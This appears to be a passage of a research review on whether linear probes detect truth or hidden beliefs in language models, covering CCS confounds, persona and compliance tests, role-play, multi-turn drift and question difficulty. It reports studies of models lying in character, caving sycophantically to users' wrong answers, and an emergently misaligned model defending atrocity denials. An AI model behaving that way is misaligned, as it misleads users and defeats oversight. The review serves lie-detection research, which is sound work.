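The loss can't go below zero, so this probe is optimal, although it only counts letters. Their second theorem starts from any existing probe. If one replaces both outputs $p$ with $1-p$ for some of the questions, the answers to those questions flip and the loss stays the same. Any set of answers is therefore available at the same loss. (This theorem uses a corrected confidence loss that treats outputs near 1 like outputs near 0.)

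Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems show only that such probes exist. A linear probe may be unable to compute the rule, and training may never find it. A language model is unlikely to represent whether a question has an even number of letters. Experiments are therefore needed to determine which properties CCS finds in practice.

### What CCS probes found instead

Levinstein and Herrmann trained CCS probes on LLaMA 30b, using simple statements about science and companies paired with their negations. About half the statements of each kind were true, so a probe that detected truth would have an average output near 0.5 for both kinds.

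| Layer | CCS loss | Accuracy (%) | Average output, affirmative | Average output, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 0.013 | 50.2 | 0.389 | 0.601 |
| 56 | 0.003 | 56.8 | 0.990 | 0.012 |
| 60 | 0.009 | 55.2 | 0.968 | 0.035 |

At layers 56 and 60, the probes reached a low loss by detecting whether the sentence contained a negation. At layer 52, they detected another property that was no more useful. Across all training runs, accuracy ranged from 50%, the lowest possible score, to 57%.

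The probes in the table were small neural networks, not linear probes, which affects how far the result applies to Burns and colleagues' method. Once the researchers subtract each group's average activation, any linear probe gives the two groups the same average score before the sigmoid, so it can't separate them as cleanly as the table shows. But Levinstein and Herrmann's linear probes were only 53% to 56% accurate too, despite a low loss, so they must have relied on some other property unrelated to truth.

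CCS sometimes works on such pairs. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) trained CCS probes on statements about cities paired with their negations, and on number comparisons paired with their opposites. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, these probes transferred to other datasets about as well as probes trained with labels. Whether CCS finds truth seems to depend on which feature is most prominent in the activations, and one cannot tell from a low loss which feature it found.

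Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding a prominent feature, the word "Banana" or "Shed", at random to the end of each prompt. The task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and their largest model was Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters. CCS and two standard methods for finding structure in unlabelled data classified the reviews well without the added words, but their accuracy fell to 50% with them. The two standard methods mostly sorted the reviews by the added word, and many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, did so perfectly. Both texts in a pair end in the same word but need opposite outputs, so these probes must have used the word in combination with "positive" or "negative".

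In a more realistic version of the experiment, the prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. It then gave a randomly chosen opinion of hers and ended with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative". The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. An instruction-tuned model, T5-FLAN-XXL, showed a similar pattern only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

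This doesn't prove that the probes read a representation of Alice's beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues note that a probe could get the same result by detecting whether the last "positive" or "negative" matches the earlier one. The prompt also states that everyone copies Alice, which makes an ending that agrees with her more plausible, so the probes may have detected how plausible the text was.

The third experiment removed these cues. In the worked examples, Alice identified the topics of short texts but always gave a wrong answer when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. The final text came with no stated opinion. On texts about companies, nearly half the CCS probes for Chinchilla gave the answer Alice would have given, though they did well on other topics. The two standard methods mostly gave the correct topic, and T5-FLAN-XXL was not affected. So the evidence that unsupervised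 probes pick up a character's implied view comes from only one method and one model.

Probes trained with labels did well in all these experiments, but Farquhar and colleagues tested them on the training examples, which is lenient. The added words and opinions were also random, so they were unrelated to the correct labels. Training with labels can teach a probe to ignore a prominent feature that is unrelated to the labels, but not one that matches them.

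### Likelihood, length and word frequency

A probe may detect how probable a text is to the language model instead of whether it is true. Marks and Tegmark found that the log-probability Llama 2 70B assigned to a statement correlated with its truth at 0.85 for statements about cities and 0.95 for the meanings of Spanish words. A probe that detected only probable text would do well on both. For negated statements the correlations were −0.63 and −0.89, because after "The city of Paris is not in", the model assigns the highest probability of any country to "France", which makes the statement false.

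They also trained probes directly on likelihood, using 10,000 pieces of text generated by a language model, such as fragments of market reports and programming questions. Each text ended in either the most probable token or the hundredth most probable. Probes trained to distinguish the two endings were accurate on the Spanish statements but worse than chance on datasets where probable statements tend to be false. Probes trained on cities classified nearly all the negated Spanish statements correctly. A probe that followed likelihood would have been wrong on most of those statements, so likelihood can't explain the result.

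The likelihood probes were trained on the last token of miscellaneous text, so they may have missed a more general sense of plausibility. Another experiment suggests that likelihood affects the model's answers. Marks and Tegmark shifted the activations along each probe's direction while the model judged Spanish statements as true or false. A score of 0 means the shift had no effect, and 1 means the model labeled false statements true as confidently as it labeled true ones true, or the reverse. In Llama 2 13B, one direction derived from the likelihood data scored 0.70 for making false statements seem true and 0.54 for making true ones seem false. The corresponding direction from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 and 0.97. Marks and Tegmark could not fully explain why the likelihood direction worked so well, though the close match between likelihood and truth in the Spanish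 statements may have helped. If a model's answers partly follow plausibility, an accurate truth probe will contradict some of them even without any concealment.

The probability a language model gives a sentence also reflects the sentence's length and wording. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) found that the scores models gave to plausible and implausible sentences overlapped considerably. Each model's performance depended on at least three of five surface properties, which included length and word frequency, while human judgments of plausibility depended on none of them.

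Azaria and Mitchell argue that their probe mostly avoids this influence. One of their comparisons cancels out length and word frequency. They measured the probability OPT-6.7b assigned to a statement after "It is true that" and after "It is false that", and chose the more probable version. This method was right 55.9% of the time, while the best probe was right 71%. A classifier trained on sentence representations from BERT, an older language model, reached only 54.3%, so wording and topic alone probably don't explain the probe's success.

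They also list 17 example sentences with the probability of each and the probe's score. The probe gave "The Earth is flat" only 0.03, even though the model assigned the sentence a fairly high probability. But the probe's score also changed with wording. It gave "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" 0.99, the same sentence with a typo in his surname 0.71, and a version with the rare word "basketeer" 0.05. These examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how much length or familiar wording affects the probe in general.

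### Breaking the coincidences

The usual reply to Levinstein and Herrmann is to choose training data in which the rival property does not coincide with truth. Marks and Tegmark did this by training on statements and their opposites. A feature that correlates with truth in one set and with falsehood in the other, such as the association between a city and a country, then no longer helps the probe. This improved transfer, mostly to other negated statements. Adding "$x$ is smaller than $y$" to a training set of "$x$ is larger than $y$" also helped, even though most of the test statements looked nothing like number comparisons.

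Researchers can use the same approach against most of the properties on Levinstein and Herrmann's list. Misconceptions separate truth from common belief, and researchers can label them because reliable sources have refuted them. Sums separate truth from what textbooks assert, since few textbooks state that 37 + 15 = 52 but anyone can check it. Poulis and colleagues' probe transferred well from such sums to simple facts, and it can't have learned "asserted in textbooks" from the sums. Researchers can also create the fact themselves, as Jayabahu did by putting a secret value in the prompt. There is no common belief about that value, and nobody can look it up. The second premise is therefore too strong if it means that researchers can label only public, uncontroversial facts.

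But each new dataset can introduce its own coincidences. In Jayabahu's experiment, the truth was whatever the prompt stated. TruthfulQA sets truth against common misconceptions, but the probe that Liu and colleagues trained on it alone did poorly elsewhere, so it had learned something particular to TruthfulQA. Opposed datasets are most useful together, because a rival property then has to match truth in all of them. The next section covers tests that set truth against likelihood, obedience to instructions and a character's beliefs.

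As with any inference from data, no finite set of statements can rule out every property other than truth that a probe might be detecting. It matters more which of these properties a language model is likely to represent. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, give one reason to expect a representation of truth. They trained a very small transformer on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true ones, and false with false. The model first memorised individual facts, then learned to separate true statements from false ones along a direction, which helped it predict the text that followed. In real text, learning to predict what follows could also favour representations of related properties, such as whether a passage comes from a careful source.

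Farquhar and colleagues expect language models to also represent the beliefs of many groups and individuals, because this helps predict what people write. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) offers some support, describing an experiment in which linear probes recovered both what was true in a short story and what its main character believed. Schouten and colleagues accept that a model's beliefs are difficult to separate from commonly held ones. Marks and Tegmark likewise concede that they can't distinguish truth from common belief using their simple, uncontroversial statements.

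Researchers can use varied data to rule out any rival property they can name and test, except the property of being what a well-informed person would accept, because well-informed people supply the labels. This makes little difference for everyday facts, which well-informed people nearly always get right. It matters when the model is more accurate than the people who labelled the data. Suppose a model finds an error in a standard reference work and reports it. A probe that had learned what well-informed people accept would classify the report as false, and the model would appear to be lying about something it had got right.

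## Instructions, role-play and conversational context

A language model usually receives instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's first message. Suppose the system prompt is "You are a staunch flat-earther" and a user asks whether the Earth is round. The model replies that it is flat. A probe trained on bare statements about cities and translations classifies the reply as false, so it disagrees with the model's answer.

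When a system prompt tells a model to play a character, the model and the probe may disagree even though both are working properly. The model answers in character, while the probe classifies the claim without regard to the character. The answer and the probe's output concern different things, so premise 2 of the inference to hidden belief fails. The model also isn't hiding anything, since anyone can remove the system prompt, ask again and get the ordinary answer.

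A probe that classified "The Earth is flat" as true under this prompt would be harder to interpret. The model might now treat the claim as true, or the result might reflect what a flat-earther believes or which reply fits the instruction.

To handle this ambiguity, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, define a model's default belief as what it consistently says as a helpful assistant with no incentive to lie. They count any contradiction of that belief as a lie, even when the model is in character. Their reason is practical: the user reads the same falsehood whatever caused it. By this definition the flat-earther lies, but "lie" no longer implies an intention to deceive or conceal. Even a probe that detected such lies perfectly would therefore not show that the model was concealing anything.

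### Fifteen characters who deny facts

Von Klinski and colleagues wrote system prompts for 15 personas to test whether probes follow the model's default belief or the character's. Five personas exist in the real world, such as a flat-earther and an astrologer, five come from fiction, such as a British wizard, and five come from the history of science, such as an astronomer who believes that the Sun circles the Earth. They gave each persona about 100 yes-no questions whose correct answers contradict its beliefs.

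Three models (Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B) answered each question twice, once in character and once as a helpful assistant. The researchers kept a question only if all three models gave the true answer as the assistant and clearly denied it in character. This left 1,486 questions and 8,916 responses, which one of the researchers checked by hand.

They then tested eight probes from earlier work, along with a version of one of them adapted to chat format. Most separated the true answers from the false ones well, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 in Llama. But every false answer followed a persona prompt and every true one followed the assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting only the prompt.

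The second test removed this shortcut. The researchers placed both answers after the same persona prompt, as if the model had written each one in character. The flat-earther says the Earth is a globe in one version and flat in the other, and the probe has to rank the globe answer higher.

Several probes failed, including one based on the idea that asking a model to assess a claim can make the claim's truth easier to read. After each answer, the researchers ask "Did you lie?" and the probe reads the activation at the model's yes or no. Its AUROC in Llama fell from 0.901 to 0.328, so it usually ranked the character's false answer above the true one. When both answers followed the assistant prompt, its AUROC was 0.991. The answers were identical in the two conditions, so the change in system prompt alone reversed the probe's ranking.

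### Likelihood, persona belief and compliance

Under the shared persona prompt, the true answer differs from the false one in three other ways. It is a less probable continuation, it contradicts the character's belief, and it disobeys the instruction to play the character. For each property, Von Klinski and colleagues built a dataset in which that property points to the false answer.

The test for likelihood uses a quiz that awards points for wrong answers. After 16 rounds, nearly all answered wrongly, the model assigns a higher probability to the wrong answer to the next question than to the right one. The prompt also prints the correct answer each time, so a probe could score well by comparing the reply with the prompt, which makes this test easier than it looks.

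For persona belief, the system prompt introduces a character, Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. The reply may agree or disagree with her, so neither answer breaks an instruction. The probe has to rank "42" above "13".

In the compliance test, the prompt asks "What is 7+6?" and requests a number in square brackets. The true answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting instruction, while the false answer, "[11]", follows it.

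The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Separate prompts | Shared persona prompt | Likelihood test | Persona belief test | Compliance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare true and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Statements after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
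| Role-play with a motive to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Statements plus instruction-conflicting answers (new probe) | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The probes did worst on compliance. Seven of the nine earlier probes, counting the adapted version, scored below 0.2, so they nearly always ranked a wrong sum in the right brackets higher. The only one above 0.5 scored 0.956, but it ranked all of Nora's false sums above the true ones. Results were less uniform in the Gemma models. For example, the probe trained on honest and dishonest replies to the same prompt scored 0.989 on compliance in Gemma 3 and 0.355 in Gemma 4.

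These scores matter for claims about hidden belief because auditors often test models under instructions. A probe that partly detects compliance will flag a truthful answer that breaks a formatting rule and accept a false answer that follows it, and neither result is evidence of what the model believes.

### Training on answers that break the instruction

The new probe in the last row is a logistic regression, like most of the others, and differs mainly in its training data. Von Klinski and colleagues started with true and false statements in chat format, both affirmative and negated, and added questions with an instruction to answer wrongly. In one prompt, they told the model always to answer "No" and then asked whether oxygen has the symbol O. They supplied both "Yes" and "No" as replies and labelled "Yes" as true.

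The model would almost always follow the instruction, giving the false reply more than 99% of the probability it assigns to the two replies. A probe that relied on likelihood or compliance would get every label wrong on these examples, so training pushes the probe being trained towards something else.

The perfect scores on the three confound tests are unsurprising, as von Klinski and colleagues say, because they chose the training data to separate these properties from truth. The persona result is more informative because the training data contained no personas. Under the shared prompt, the new probe scored 0.976 in Llama, 0.900 in Gemma 3 and 0.988 in Gemma 4. For the flat-earther in Llama, it scored 0.992.

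The conflicting answers explain only part of this improvement. In Llama, reading the activation at the marker that ends the model's turn, instead of at the statement's last word, raised the bare-statement probe's score under the shared prompt from 0.607 to 0.898. Chat format added nothing further in Llama, and the conflicting answers brought the score to about 0.98. The conflicting answers mattered much more in Gemma 4, where the chat-format probe scored only 0.215 without them.

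Von Klinski and colleagues still expect to find other confounds. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three confound tests but only 0.171 under the shared persona prompt, so some fourth property must have affected its score. The model may be answering the follow-up question in character too. A committed flat-earther who has just said that the Earth is a globe has lied by their own standards, so "yes" would be the right answer for that character.

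The new probe also did worst on fictional characters. For the British wizard, it scored 0.892 in Llama and 0.693 in Gemma 3 under the shared prompt. One of the wizard's questions is whether a winged horse is a living animal, and the "true" answer is no. Readers of a novel with winged horses would say yes without believing that such animals exist. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models represent facts about well-documented fictional worlds together with facts about the real one.

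Even a perfect score would not establish whose belief the probe detects. The researchers removed every question that the assistant got wrong, so its default belief matches the truth throughout the dataset. Distinguishing the two would require questions that the assistant consistently gets wrong.

### Claims that depend on a premise

A prompt can also change a claim's truth value without introducing a character. Suppose the prompt asserts that the Earth is flat (Q) and the next statement is that a ship sailing west will reach an edge (H). Schouten and colleagues distinguish three beliefs that a probe might then detect. A prior belief ignores the prompt. A conditional belief takes Q for granted. A marginal belief allows for the model's own doubts about Q:

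$$P(H) = P(H \mid Q)\,P(Q) + P(H \mid \text{not } Q)\,P(\text{not } Q)$$

Suppose the model gives Q a probability of 0.01, and H a probability of 0.9 if Q is true and 0.001 otherwise. Its overall probability for H is then about 0.01. If the probe detects either the conditional probability of 0.9 or the overall one, and the model's answer expresses the other, the two will contradict each other with high confidence even though the model's beliefs are consistent.

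Schouten and colleagues tested which kind probes detect, using older Llama 2 and OLMo models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. They took school science questions, such as when New York has its shortest days, and put relevant facts before each proposed answer. In the prompt, they labelled these facts either correct or incorrect.

In Llama 2 7B, premises in the prompt affected even a probe trained on statements without premises. For answers that followed from the facts in the prompt, the probe's average probability was 0.75 when the facts were labelled correct and 0.61 when they were labelled incorrect. For answers that contradicted the facts, the averages were 0.25 and 0.39. This is closer to a conditional belief than to a marginal one, which shouldn't depend on the premises in the prompt. Schouten and colleagues found no layer at which a probe was accurate but unaffected by the premises, so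 a probe trained on bare statements may not give a context-free reading even when a researcher wants one.

The probe also responded to premises that should have had no effect. A premise with its letters replaced by random ones changed the probe's output 0.89 times as much as the real premise did, and a true but unhelpful fact changed it 0.85 times as much. Training the probe with premises present reduced these ratios to 0.43 and 0.56.

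The model's own answers, read from the probabilities of "correct" and "incorrect", had almost the same fault, with figures of 0.96 and 0.90, so the problem is not specific to the probe. Schouten and colleagues also intervened on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, moving the activations of a premise towards "false" along the truth direction. This lowered the probability of conclusions that followed from the premise by up to about ten percentage points. So the model seems to use something along this direction when it draws conclusions from a prompt.

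### Do models come to believe the role?

Prompting a model to play a flat-earther might change what it represents as true as well as what it says. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, tested this with 15 historical personas, including Charles Darwin and Marie Curie. For each persona, they compared false statements that people of the time believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, with false statements on the same topics that those people would have rejected. If playing Darwin changes what the model represents as true, the statements believed in his time should move towards "true" and the others should not.

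With only a system prompt, Llama 3.3 70B adopted the persona's identity every time. For all 15 personas, the probe's scores for false statements the persona would have believed rose relative to its scores for other false statements, but did not reach the range for true statements. Part of this relative increase had little to do with the particular persona. When the prompt instead contained 32 biographical facts about the person, the increase was 0.88 on the probe's raw scale, compared with 0.67 for facts about other historical people and 0.33 for neutral facts about the world.

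Sturgeon and colleagues also changed the models through further training. One method trained the model on 300 answers written in character. Another, Open Character Training, started from a written description of the character's outlook and also trained the model to describe itself as that character. For comparison, they included a model trained on bad medical advice that showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of harmful material makes a model behave badly in general.

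They scaled the probe's scores so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1, and retrained the probe for each changed model. They also presented the false claims as the model's own statements and challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They then asked questions whose answers depended on the claims. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

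| Training | Shift towards "true" | Claims defended when challenged | Claims used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The ordinary persona training changed what the model said, but hardly changed the probe's reading or the model's willingness to stand by its claims. Emergent misalignment changed all three. The figures of 0.12 and 0.28 aren't exactly comparable, because the 0.28 comes from a different set of claims, such as denials of historical atrocities, and from layer 56 rather than layer 30. At layer 56, Open Character Training moved the persona's beliefs 0.20 further towards "true" than the matched falsehoods, which narrows the difference.

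Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that role-play is shallow, but that Open Character Training begins to change what the larger model represents as true. The probe scores and the behaviour support each other, though only weakly for individual statements (a correlation of 0.21 between a statement's score and whether the model defended it). The probes may also detect plausibility, since the superseded theories that the persona believes scored about 0.38 in the unchanged model, well above ordinary falsehoods. Training on 300 answers raised their score by only 0.05, to 0.43.

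Sturgeon and colleagues put the statements in the user's message. Von Klinski and colleagues criticise this practice because the model might never have made such claims itself. Moving the statements into the model's own turn did not change the results significantly. Chat format alone had a larger effect. At layers 24 to 30 of Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on plain text ranked simple facts no better than chance when they appeared in a chat message, but at layer 56 its AUROC was 0.92. Von Klinski and colleagues read the bare-statement probe at layer 18, which may help explain why it did so badly on their personas.

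### The same answer at a later turn

A conversation can change a probe's reading even if the model repeats itself word for word. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, asked models short trivia questions, trained a probe to predict from the activations whether the first answer was correct, and then kept the probe fixed. The user's second message asked for the answer again, agreed with it, or called it wrong and gave another. Tran compared the probe with the model's stated confidence, the likelihood of the answer's words, and P(True), the model's own check of the answer.

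In Qwen2.5-7B, with 200 questions, the four signals moved in different directions.

| User's second message | Stated confidence | Likelihood | Probe | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| asks again | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | +0.01 |
| agrees | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.15 | 0.00 |
| objects and gives a wrong answer | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.03 | −0.26 |
| objects and gives the correct answer | −0.15 | +0.09 | +0.17 | 0.00 |

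Asking again corrected none of the model's errors. On the 81 questions it got wrong both times, the probe's score still rose by an average of 0.38, while P(True) rose by only 0.01. In 67 of these cases the answer was identical, so only the surrounding conversation had changed. If an answer's score rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the probe goes from disagreeing with the model to agreeing with it, and an auditor might conclude that the model first lied and later came to believe the false answer.

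Tran argues that the probe tracks whichever answer the model keeps, not whether that answer is true. But part of the rise in scores for wrong answers could have come from how the probe was trained. It had trained on the same first answers and ranked them perfectly, so wrong answers started near 0 and could hardly move except upwards. Tran therefore repeated the analysis with questions that the probe had not seen. The rise was still 0.32 in Qwen2.5-7B and 0.20 in Llama 3 8B, but it did not hold up in four other models. The finding is reasonably secure for one model and tentative for the rest.

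The signals also diverged when the user pushed a wrong answer. On the held-out questions, the probe's AUROC for correctness fell from 0.848 to 0.649 and likelihood's fell from 0.852 to 0.630, while P(True) stayed at about 0.86. When the model gave up a correct answer for the user's wrong one, P(True) fell by 0.85, so the model mostly rejected the answer it had just adopted when asked to check it. This looks more like a real gap between answer and assessment than most cases in this section, and it resembles the sycophantic answers that Ying and colleagues counted as lies. But the gap appears in the model's own output, and the probe was a poorer guide to it than P(True).

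### Faulty probes and changed models

Researchers have to decide what a probe is supposed to detect before they can call a context-dependent reading an error. A probe that ranks "The Earth is flat" highly under the flat-earther prompt is a bad detector of the model's default belief, but it might detect the character's belief well.

Once it is settled what a probe should detect, a second probe can show that the first is faulty, just as it can on a new dataset. In Gemma 3, a probe trained on instructed honesty and dishonesty scored 0.201 under the shared persona prompt, while von Klinski and colleagues' new probe scored 0.900. Information about which answer was true was still present, so the first probe's reading is weak evidence of whether the prompt had changed the model's view.

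The model itself is more likely to have changed if its behaviour shifts and the readings of a probe retrained for the new conditions shift too. Both happened with emergent misalignment. The truth direction rotated, leaving a cosine of only about 0.58 between the old and new directions, which could have made an old probe misleading. But a retrained probe also scored the false claims closer to "true", and the model defended those claims and reasoned from them. If such a model denies an atrocity, a probe that still classifies the denial as false is weak evidence of a hidden belief that the atrocity happened.

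Long conversations are harder to classify. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) told Gemma 3 27B that it was "opposite day" and gave it examples of reversed answers. Their factuality probe then ranked false answers above true ones. They retrained the probe with opposite-day prompts included, much as von Klinski and colleagues used instruction-conflicting answers. The new probe's rankings still reversed during a role-play in which the model spoke of the spiritual power of chakras and eventually described itself as a god. This happened only on questions related to the conversation, and the probe's scores for basic science facts stayed roughly the same. A science-fiction story clearly presented as fiction had a much weaker effect.

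The probe's results on general facts stayed stable, so it had not simply stopped working. This suggests that the model changed how it represented the topic. But the probe's training included no role-play conversations, so it may have missed a direction that still marked those claims as false. Von Klinski and colleagues' probe worked fairly well on characters in the same model, though only with a system prompt and a single question. Training a probe on true and false answers inside long role-plays, then testing it on role-plays about other topics, would help decide between the two explanations.

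## Differences in question difficulty

Researchers train many probes on the model's own answers instead of ready-made statements. They have the model answer a large set of questions, mark each answer right or wrong, and train the probe to predict the marks from the model's activations. Such a probe can score well without detecting whether any given answer is correct, because it can learn to recognize the kinds of questions the model usually gets wrong. An obscure name or a problem with many steps may be enough for the probe to predict a wrong answer.

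Suppose a model answers 500 easy questions, 90% of them correctly, and 500 hard ones, 30% of them correctly. That makes 600 correct answers, of which 75% are to easy questions, and 400 wrong ones, of which 87.5% are to hard questions. A probe that detects only difficulty gives all the easy questions one score and all the hard ones a lower score. If we draw a correct and a wrong answer at random, the probe ranks them properly when the correct one is to an easy question and the wrong one to a hard question. When both are equally difficult, their scores tie, which counts as half:

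$$\text{AUROC} = 0.75 \times 0.875 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.75 \times 0.125 + 0.25 \times 0.875) = 0.81$$

Within any one question, all answers tie and the AUROC is 0.5.

With its threshold between the two scores, this probe classifies all 500 answers to hard questions as wrong, and 350 of them are. Each confident answer among the 500 then appears to contradict the model's internal representation. But the probe would have given the same low score to any other answer, including the correct one, so the score only shows that the model tends to fail on such questions. A student can know that most people fail a certain kind of exam question and still sincerely believe their own answer to it.

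Real probes can be hard to distinguish from this one. When models had to write the conclusion of an argument, Villuri and colleagues used four features, such as the number of premises and the length of the prompt, to predict success on new structures. These predictions were better than those of any probe that read the activations before the answer.

### The claim that models know more than they show

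*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim of this kind, that a model may encode the correct answer internally while generating a wrong one. They trained probes to detect errors in models' answers and found that the activations at the tokens of the answer itself were the most informative.

Question difficulty could explain part of a probe's ability to detect errors. On TriviaQA, a probe applied to the question alone, before the model had written anything, predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.77. Probes trained on one dataset and tested on another rarely beat scores computed from the model's output probabilities.

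Difficulty can't explain the result of the other main experiment by Orgad and colleagues. They sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. All 30 answers are to the same question, so a probe that detected only difficulty would choose at random. For some types of error, using the probe's choice raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points. Orgad and colleagues say this hints that the model knows the right answer but something causes it to generate the wrong one. The result suggests that the activations help to tell right answers from wrong ones, but it doesn't show that the model regarded its usual answer as wrong when giving it.

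### How much the question alone reveals

One way to measure the effect of difficulty is to train a second classifier that is given only the question. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, did this for three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. The 784 questions covered well-known facts, obscure facts, and events after the models' training data ended. Qwen3-1.7B answered 62%, 33% and 20% of these correctly, respectively, so knowing only a question's category makes it much easier to predict whether the model will answer correctly.

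The probe read the activation at the end of the prompt, before the model wrote its first word. Kazei compared the probe's accuracy with that of four classifiers that used features of the question, such as its words, length, subject and category, and counted only the amount by which the probe beat the best of the four.

| What the probe predicts in Qwen3-1.7B | Questions | Lead (percentage points) |
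|---|---|---|
| Correct answer or not | all | +2.4 |
| Correct answer or not | well-known and obscure facts | +3.0 |
| Correct answer or not | obscure facts only | −2.5 |
| Refusal or wrong answer | all that ended in either | +7.4 |
| Refusal or wrong answer | later events only | +9.6 |

The leads for correctness were no larger than the variation between test samples, which was 3 to 6 points, while the leads for refusal were about four times the variation. The refusal lead was 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B and an uncertain 2.2 points for Llama 3.2 3B.

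Kazei explains the contrast by what the model has to represent. Refusing is the model's own decision, so the activations just before its first word must contain it. But an answer's correctness depends on the world, and the model can write the answer without representing whether it is correct. The refusals did not seem to conceal knowledge. When Kazei pushed Qwen's activations away from refusal on 30 questions it had refused, 77% of the results were wrong answers.

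But the probe's lead for correctness isn't small for every model and dataset. In Llama, it was much larger on samples from TriviaQA and PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying fame.

| Model | PopQA (points) | TriviaQA (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +4.4 | +9.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +24.9 | +21.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, without refusals | +20.8 | +17.7 |

Kazei suggests that post-training explains the difference. Meta trained Llama 3 to refuse questions it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly, and the reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such step. This remains a guess, because the model families differ in other ways too. Size doesn't seem to be the reason, because Qwen3-4B is larger than this Llama model but had a lead of only 5.8 points on PopQA.

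Llama's activations therefore predict its success much better than the question-only classifiers could. But those classifiers were crude. One that counts words may not distinguish a famous name from an obscure one, while any language model would.

### Probes on another model's activations

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) used a stronger baseline. They gave the same questions to Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, then trained probes to predict whether one of these models would answer correctly, using either that model's own activations or another model's. For example, Gemma's activations can reflect how hard a question is in general, but they don't record what happened inside Qwen.

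On two sets of mathematics problems, a model's own activations predicted its success no better than another model's did. On three sets of factual questions, two of the three models' own activations had no clear advantage over another model's.

Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems, so a probe that predicts whether Gemma will answer correctly also predicts whether Qwen will. Ashuach and colleagues suspected that shared mistakes were hiding an advantage to probing a model's own activations, so they tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other wrong. On those questions, a model's own activations did better than the other model's in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, by about 5%, but they still had no advantage in mathematics.

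The 5% may overestimate what is private to each model. The two models always have opposite results on these questions, so anything a probe has learned about Gemma's success leads it to wrong predictions for Qwen. The probe on the other model's activations therefore does worse, even if the model's own probe has gained nothing. All the probes also did much worse on these questions than on the full sets.

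Ashuach and colleagues, like Kazei, read the activations before the model had answered, so even a private signal of this kind would not be a hidden judgment of an answer. It might instead show whether the model is about to recall something or to guess. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that internal states mainly reflect such recall rather than truthfulness. Ashuach and colleagues also cite a finding that when a model errs because it retrieved something false, its internal states look the same as when it answers correctly. If so, a correctness probe would detect guesses but miss these errors, and its disagreements with the model would be concentrated on questions where the model has no settled view.

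### Two answers to the same question

Comparing a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question removes the effect of difficulty without having to measure it. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, made this comparison in a 2.6-billion-parameter model that passes every token through the same 48 layers four times. The model worked through logic puzzles with the possible answers "true", "false" and "unknown". The probe read the activations over the first 48 tokens of the model's reasoning and had to predict whether the final answer would be correct. Kirin used only attempts in which the model had not stated an answer by then.

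The probe's lead over the baseline almost disappeared when Kirin tested new puzzles and added facts about each puzzle to the baseline. On the first set of puzzles, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, while the probabilities the model had given to its own tokens reached only 0.515. This looked like an internal sign of success or failure that the output doesn't show. Kirin then generated 1,164 new puzzles and added facts such as the puzzle's length and the number of steps in the proof. The baseline reached 0.681 and the probe 0.683. Using both gave 0.734, but the result was too uncertain to rule out no improvement. The baseline had an advantage in this test because one of the added facts was which option was correct.

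The probe scored the correct answer above an incorrect answer to the same question in 74% of 73 pairs (95% interval 64% to 83%), while the baseline did so in 52%. The probe was therefore detecting something besides difficulty. But a simple classifier that read the same 48 tokens as text was right on 75% of the pairs, so whatever the probe detected was also visible in what the model had written.

The probe may have been detecting haste. In 78% of a larger set of 237 pairs, the wrong answer came earlier in the text than the correct one. The probe ranked 76% of these pairs correctly, but only 52% of the others. A model can rush to a wrong answer without believing that it is wrong.

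The result is also limited to one task and one version of the model. The probe ranked 53% of pairs correctly on school mathematics problems, and 57% on the logic puzzles in a related model. Neither figure is clearly different from chance.

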